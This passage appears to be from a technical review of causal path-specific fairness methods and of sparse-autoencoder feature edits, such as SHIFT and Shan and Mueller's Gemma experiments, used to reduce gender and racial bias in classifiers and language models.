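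Nabi and Shpitser instead fit the model under a constraint that keeps the unfair effect close to zero. In the 2017 version of their method, the model averages over the variables on unfair paths instead of using each person's own values. On the Adult data, with the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status judged unfair, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Chiappa and Gillam report about 74% for a classifier that doesn't use its inputs, so by this measure the constrained model had lost all its predictive value. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) also treats unfair effects as a constraint on prediction.

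Their own method reached 79.4% accuracy on the same task, compared with 82.7% without correction. The 79.4% depends on when training stops. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 81.7%, but the corrected marital-status variable still differed strongly between the sexes. After 20,000 steps, accuracy had dropped to 74%, the same as the useless classifier.

Some loss of accuracy is inevitable when the labels contain discrimination. Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data so that admissions discriminated directly against women. A model that used sex and department then predicted the decisions with 71.6% accuracy, and one that used only department was 67.9% accurate. Their method, which was meant to remove only the direct effect, reached 67.1%, so it lost 0.8 points more than necessary.

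### Who decides what is legitimate

Papers disagree even about the Berkeley admissions case. Chiappa and Gillam state that the effect of sex through department choice is not unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that this assumes applicants chose their departments freely. According to *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), the path could be fair or unfair, and a dataset alone may not be enough to decide which.

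*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) describes two starting points for deciding which paths are unfair. Under the sceptical view, every path from the attribute to the decision is unfair unless it passes through a "resolving variable", such as department choice, whose dependence on the attribute people accept. Under the "benevolent" view, every path is permitted unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name. The choice matters most for paths nobody has thought about, since their influence would be removed under the sceptical view and left in place under the benevolent one.

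Nabi and Shpitser take human intuition as the gold standard for fairness, and observe that a fitness test may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) calls for policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the general public to help decide which paths are unfair. Courts sometimes settle that question. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court ruled that certain aptitude tests were not related to the job, so the employer could not justify the disparities they caused.

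Better data would not resolve these disputes, because they concern values. Data also cannot always show which causal diagram is correct. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two diagrams can produce identical data even though only one contains unfair influence, and that this can happen even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables. Anyone who claims to have removed only unfair influence therefore relies on a judgement about fairness and on assumptions about causes.

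### Exempting features instead of paths

US law often exempts particular factors rather than causal paths. The Equal Pay Act allows pay differences between men and women that are due to merit or seniority, and employers can defend a disparity as a business necessity. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh et al., 2020) turns this idea into a measure. Features that the job requires, such as a coding test for a software engineer, are "critical", and all others are "general". The model may use general features to improve accuracy, but only if they add no disparity of their own.

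The approach avoids a drawback of demographic parity. When Dutta and colleagues penalised a model for any dependence between its output and the group, the model gave much less weight to the critical feature because that feature correlated with the group.

Dutta and colleagues argue that exempting every causal path through a critical feature can exempt too much, because critical and general features can reveal the group together even if neither does so alone. In the earlier exclusive-or example, suppose the critical feature is Z xor C and the general feature is the coin flip C. A model that combines them can output Z. The only causal path from Z to the output runs through the critical feature, so a rule based on paths would exempt the whole disparity. But the critical feature alone reveals nothing about the group, and the model could not have discriminated without the general one. Dutta and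 colleagues therefore count this disparity as non-exempt.

They list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have and prove that no measure computed from data alone has all six. For example, one natural measure, I(Z; Ŷ | critical features), is the information that the decision reveals about the group beyond what the critical features reveal, and it can flag a fair model. Suppose interviewers give one group a one-point bonus, and a model outputs each applicant's true ability without the bonus. Subtracting the output from the interview score then identifies the group, although the group had no effect on the output.

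### Paths in the world and paths in the network

Removing a path from the network does not necessarily remove the corresponding path in the world, or vice versa. An example from Dutta and colleagues can show both. Let Z be 1 for group A, which gets the interview bonus, and 0 for group B, and assume that ability has the same distribution in both groups. A network receives the interview score (ability + Z) and a second input equal to Z, and has learned to subtract the second input from the first.

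| Situation | Interview score | Network's output | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | ability + Z | ability | 0 |
| Engineer cuts the connection from the second input | ability + Z | ability + Z | +1 |
| Interviewers stop giving the bonus | ability | ability − Z | −1 |
| Both changes | ability | ability | 0 |

Cutting the connection that looks most suspicious opens a gap between the groups, as it did in the toy network. If the interviewers stop being biased and nobody retrains the network, its correction for their bias puts group A at a disadvantage.

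Kilbertus and colleagues use this kind of cancellation deliberately. Suppose a feature is X = β·P + other causes, where P is a proxy, and a model computes λ_P·P + λ_X·X. Increasing P by 1 changes the output by λ_P + λ_X·β, so the proxy has no overall effect if λ_P = −λ_X·β. The model can't make this correction if the proxy's column is deleted from its inputs.

A causal diagram can show a direct effect of a protected attribute on a model's predictions even when the attribute is not an input. "Direct" means only that the effect bypasses the other variables in the diagram. Nabi and Shpitser studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending and does not take race as an input. Assuming for illustration that influence through prior convictions was fair, they estimated that the direct effect of race multiplied the odds of a high-risk score by 2.1. That effect may run through other answers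 that defendants gave. The estimate is rough because they had to approximate the proprietary model from a few variables.

Several paths in the world can also end in a single network input. If having children affects the strength test result, that result combines an influence that some consider unfair with one they consider legitimate, and scaling the connection from that input would change both. Text usually contains more detail than a single test result, and a language model may represent relevant and irrelevant cues separately, in which case an edit inside the model could remove some cues and keep others.

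### SHIFT: a person chooses which features to remove

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such an edit on sparse autoencoder features. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answers, and keep those with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features, by reading the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
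3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If needed, retrain the classifier on the original data.

SHIFT was tested on short biographies, with a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. Most methods for removing such a shortcut need labelled examples that break the pattern, such as male nurses, but this data had none.

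The researchers inspected 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Matches gender" is how often the classifier's answers would be correct if they were guesses about the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession correct | Matches gender | Accuracy in worst group |
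|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing, an alternative method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 features chosen using the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

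With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The choice of unit matters, because removing neurons instead left much of the dependence on gender, even with labels that SHIFT never used. The researchers could also interpret almost none of the neurons they inspected.

SHIFT removes the features that a person considers irrelevant and keeps those about work, however strongly they correlate with gender. It resembles path-specific fairness in that a person decides which information is legitimate to use. In the training data, any feature that identifies nurses also identifies women, so the remaining features still reveal gender there. SHIFT therefore doesn't overcome the limit on what information a model can retain once an attribute is fully erased.

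The evidence comes from one pair of professions and a model with 70 million parameters. The researchers did not test removing a random 55 of the 67 features for comparison. They designed the task, so they knew which shortcut to look for, while an auditor might not recognise a subtle proxy. The autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can inspect any cues in that remainder.

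### Recognising groups without stereotyping them

Cues about a group are sometimes legitimate in one task and harmful in another. Shan and Mueller tested whether Gemma 2 9B could lose its stereotypes about professions and still associate names with groups. Each prompt listed eight items and asked the model to write a label after each. The items came from 400 names (50 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders) or from 41 professions.

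For names, Shan and Mueller measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the model's labels were from an even split:

bias = Σ P(label) · log₂ [P(label) / R(label)],

where P is the share of answers with a given label and R is the share in an even split. The formula gives 0 if a profession gets every label equally often. If it always gets the same label, the result is 1 for two genders and 2 for four racial groups.

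They chose 100 features per layer in two main ways. Attribution selects features with a large estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer. Correlation selects features whose activity goes up or down with the group label. They took features from either the name task or the profession task, set them to zero, and measured the effects on both:

| Features from | Chosen by | Name accuracy | Profession bias |
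|---|---|---|---|
| Race: no edit | | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race, names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race, names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race, names | Both criteria | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Race, professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race, professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender: no edit | | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender, names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender, names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
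| Gender, professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender, professions | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

The best result for race cut bias by 34.2% and name accuracy by only 2.1%. The best of these results for gender cut bias by 6.1% and slightly improved name accuracy. Removing features that met both criteria nearly doubled the racial bias, though it might seem the most precise edit.

The edit reduced racial bias on average, but increased it for some occupations. Bias fell by 1.45 for sheriffs, 1.27 for engineers, 1.09 for cashiers and 0.99 for developers. It rose by 0.36 for janitors, 0.31 for sewers, 0.26 for carpenters and 0.16 for counsellors. An employer that recruits carpenters would therefore get a more biased model from this edit.

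About three changed answers out of 328 would produce the 6.1% reduction in gender bias. Bias was unchanged for nearly all professions, and almost all of the reduction came from cooks (0.59), CEOs (0.54) and supervisors (0.54). Each profession appeared eight times. If a profession gets the same label all eight times and then one answer changes, its bias score falls by 0.54. With seven valid answers, it falls by 0.59.

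Winogender provides better evidence on gender. It consists of 720 sentences in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and in 240 of them the pronoun contradicts the stereotype for the occupation. Removing features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, or about 24 more correct answers, and raised overall accuracy from 78.5% to 81.4%. But every other way of choosing features raised accuracy on the 240 sentences to at least 78.3%, so the choice of method made little difference.

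### Prior collapse

Shan and Mueller also asked the model which level of education each profession requires. Here R is the actual distribution of education levels in US labour statistics, so "education bias" means a departure from those statistics. An edit should preserve the legitimate differences between professions.

Removing attribution features increased education bias by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969. The model fell back on "Bachelor" for many professions, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. For teachers, "Bachelor" rose from 75% of answers to 100%, and "Master" fell from 25% to zero. For counsellors, "Bachelor" rose from 25% to 86%, and "Master" fell from 75% to zero. The removed features had apparently helped the model distinguish between professions, and without them it gave the answer most common overall.

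Removing correlation features lowered education bias by 30.7%. The answers became more varied, but not always more sensible. For teachers, 12% of the answers were now "High school". For lawyers, the share of "Doctoral" answers fell from 100% to 43%, and 29% were now "Bachelor". The measure tends to reward variety, because a model that always gives the same answer for a profession gets a high bias score unless nearly everyone in that profession has that level of education. A lower score can therefore mean that the answers are less certain as well as that they are more accurate.

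The edits aimed at race and gender also affected education bias. Removing the attribution features found in the race–profession task increased it by 19%, and removing those from the gender–profession task increased it by 34%. Attribution edits also reduced fluency, making the output about 30% less predictable to a separate language model on average. Removing the gender–profession features made it 70.5% less predictable, while the best edit for race made it only 3.4% less predictable.

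### Are stereotypes and recognition independent?

Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms behind stereotypes and recognition are independent. The race result gives this some support because it suggests that the model can lose part of its racial bias about professions and still recognise names. General damage would probably have lowered name accuracy as well.

But this is not the pattern we would expect from independent mechanisms. The best edit removed the features that seemed to matter most for assigning race to names. If recognition had its own mechanism, this edit should have reduced name accuracy and left stereotypes unchanged. Instead, name accuracy hardly changed and stereotypes weakened. Either the model had other ways to recognise names, or the selected features did something more general. The features that Shan and Mueller describe respond to dates, numbers, technical language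 and programming syntax. They interpret these as signs of formality that the model associates with particular groups, but the features might also help the model follow the rigid list format.

The edits were not specific to one kind of bias either. Removing the attribution features for education lowered gender bias by 9.7%, more than any gender edit in the table. Shan and Mueller also don't report the usual control, which is to remove the same number of random features.

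The most serious challenge to the claim comes from the reversed format, in which the model had to write the label before the item. In that format, every race edit increased racial bias and substantially lowered name accuracy. Shan and Mueller describe race bias as "deeply entangled" with recognition, which is hard to reconcile with independence. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, attribution edits lowered racial bias by only 2.5% to 3.9%, although gender bias fell by about 24%. They could not repeat the edits on Llama models because the available autoencoders did not work well enough. The results therefore show that edits can sometimes reduce stereotypes without losing recognition, but not that the two use separate mechanisms.

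Removing whole features may be too crude. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that autoencoder features are still shared between concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, about 38% of the most active neurons were common to all four parts of speech they tested, and the figure for autoencoder features was still about 18%. To erase a concept, they compared setting features to zero with a gentler method that multiplies each activation by

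1 − P(concept | activation),

so an activation typical of the unwanted concept shrinks a lot, while one that is more typical of other concepts stays nearly the same. They scored each edit by how much more it harmed the target concept than the others. With the gentler method, editing autoencoder features beat editing ordinary neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. With zeroing, which both SHIFT and Shan and Mueller used, it did so in only 19. The concepts were categories such as parts of speech and news topics, so whether partial suppression would also separate stereotypes from recognition remains untested.
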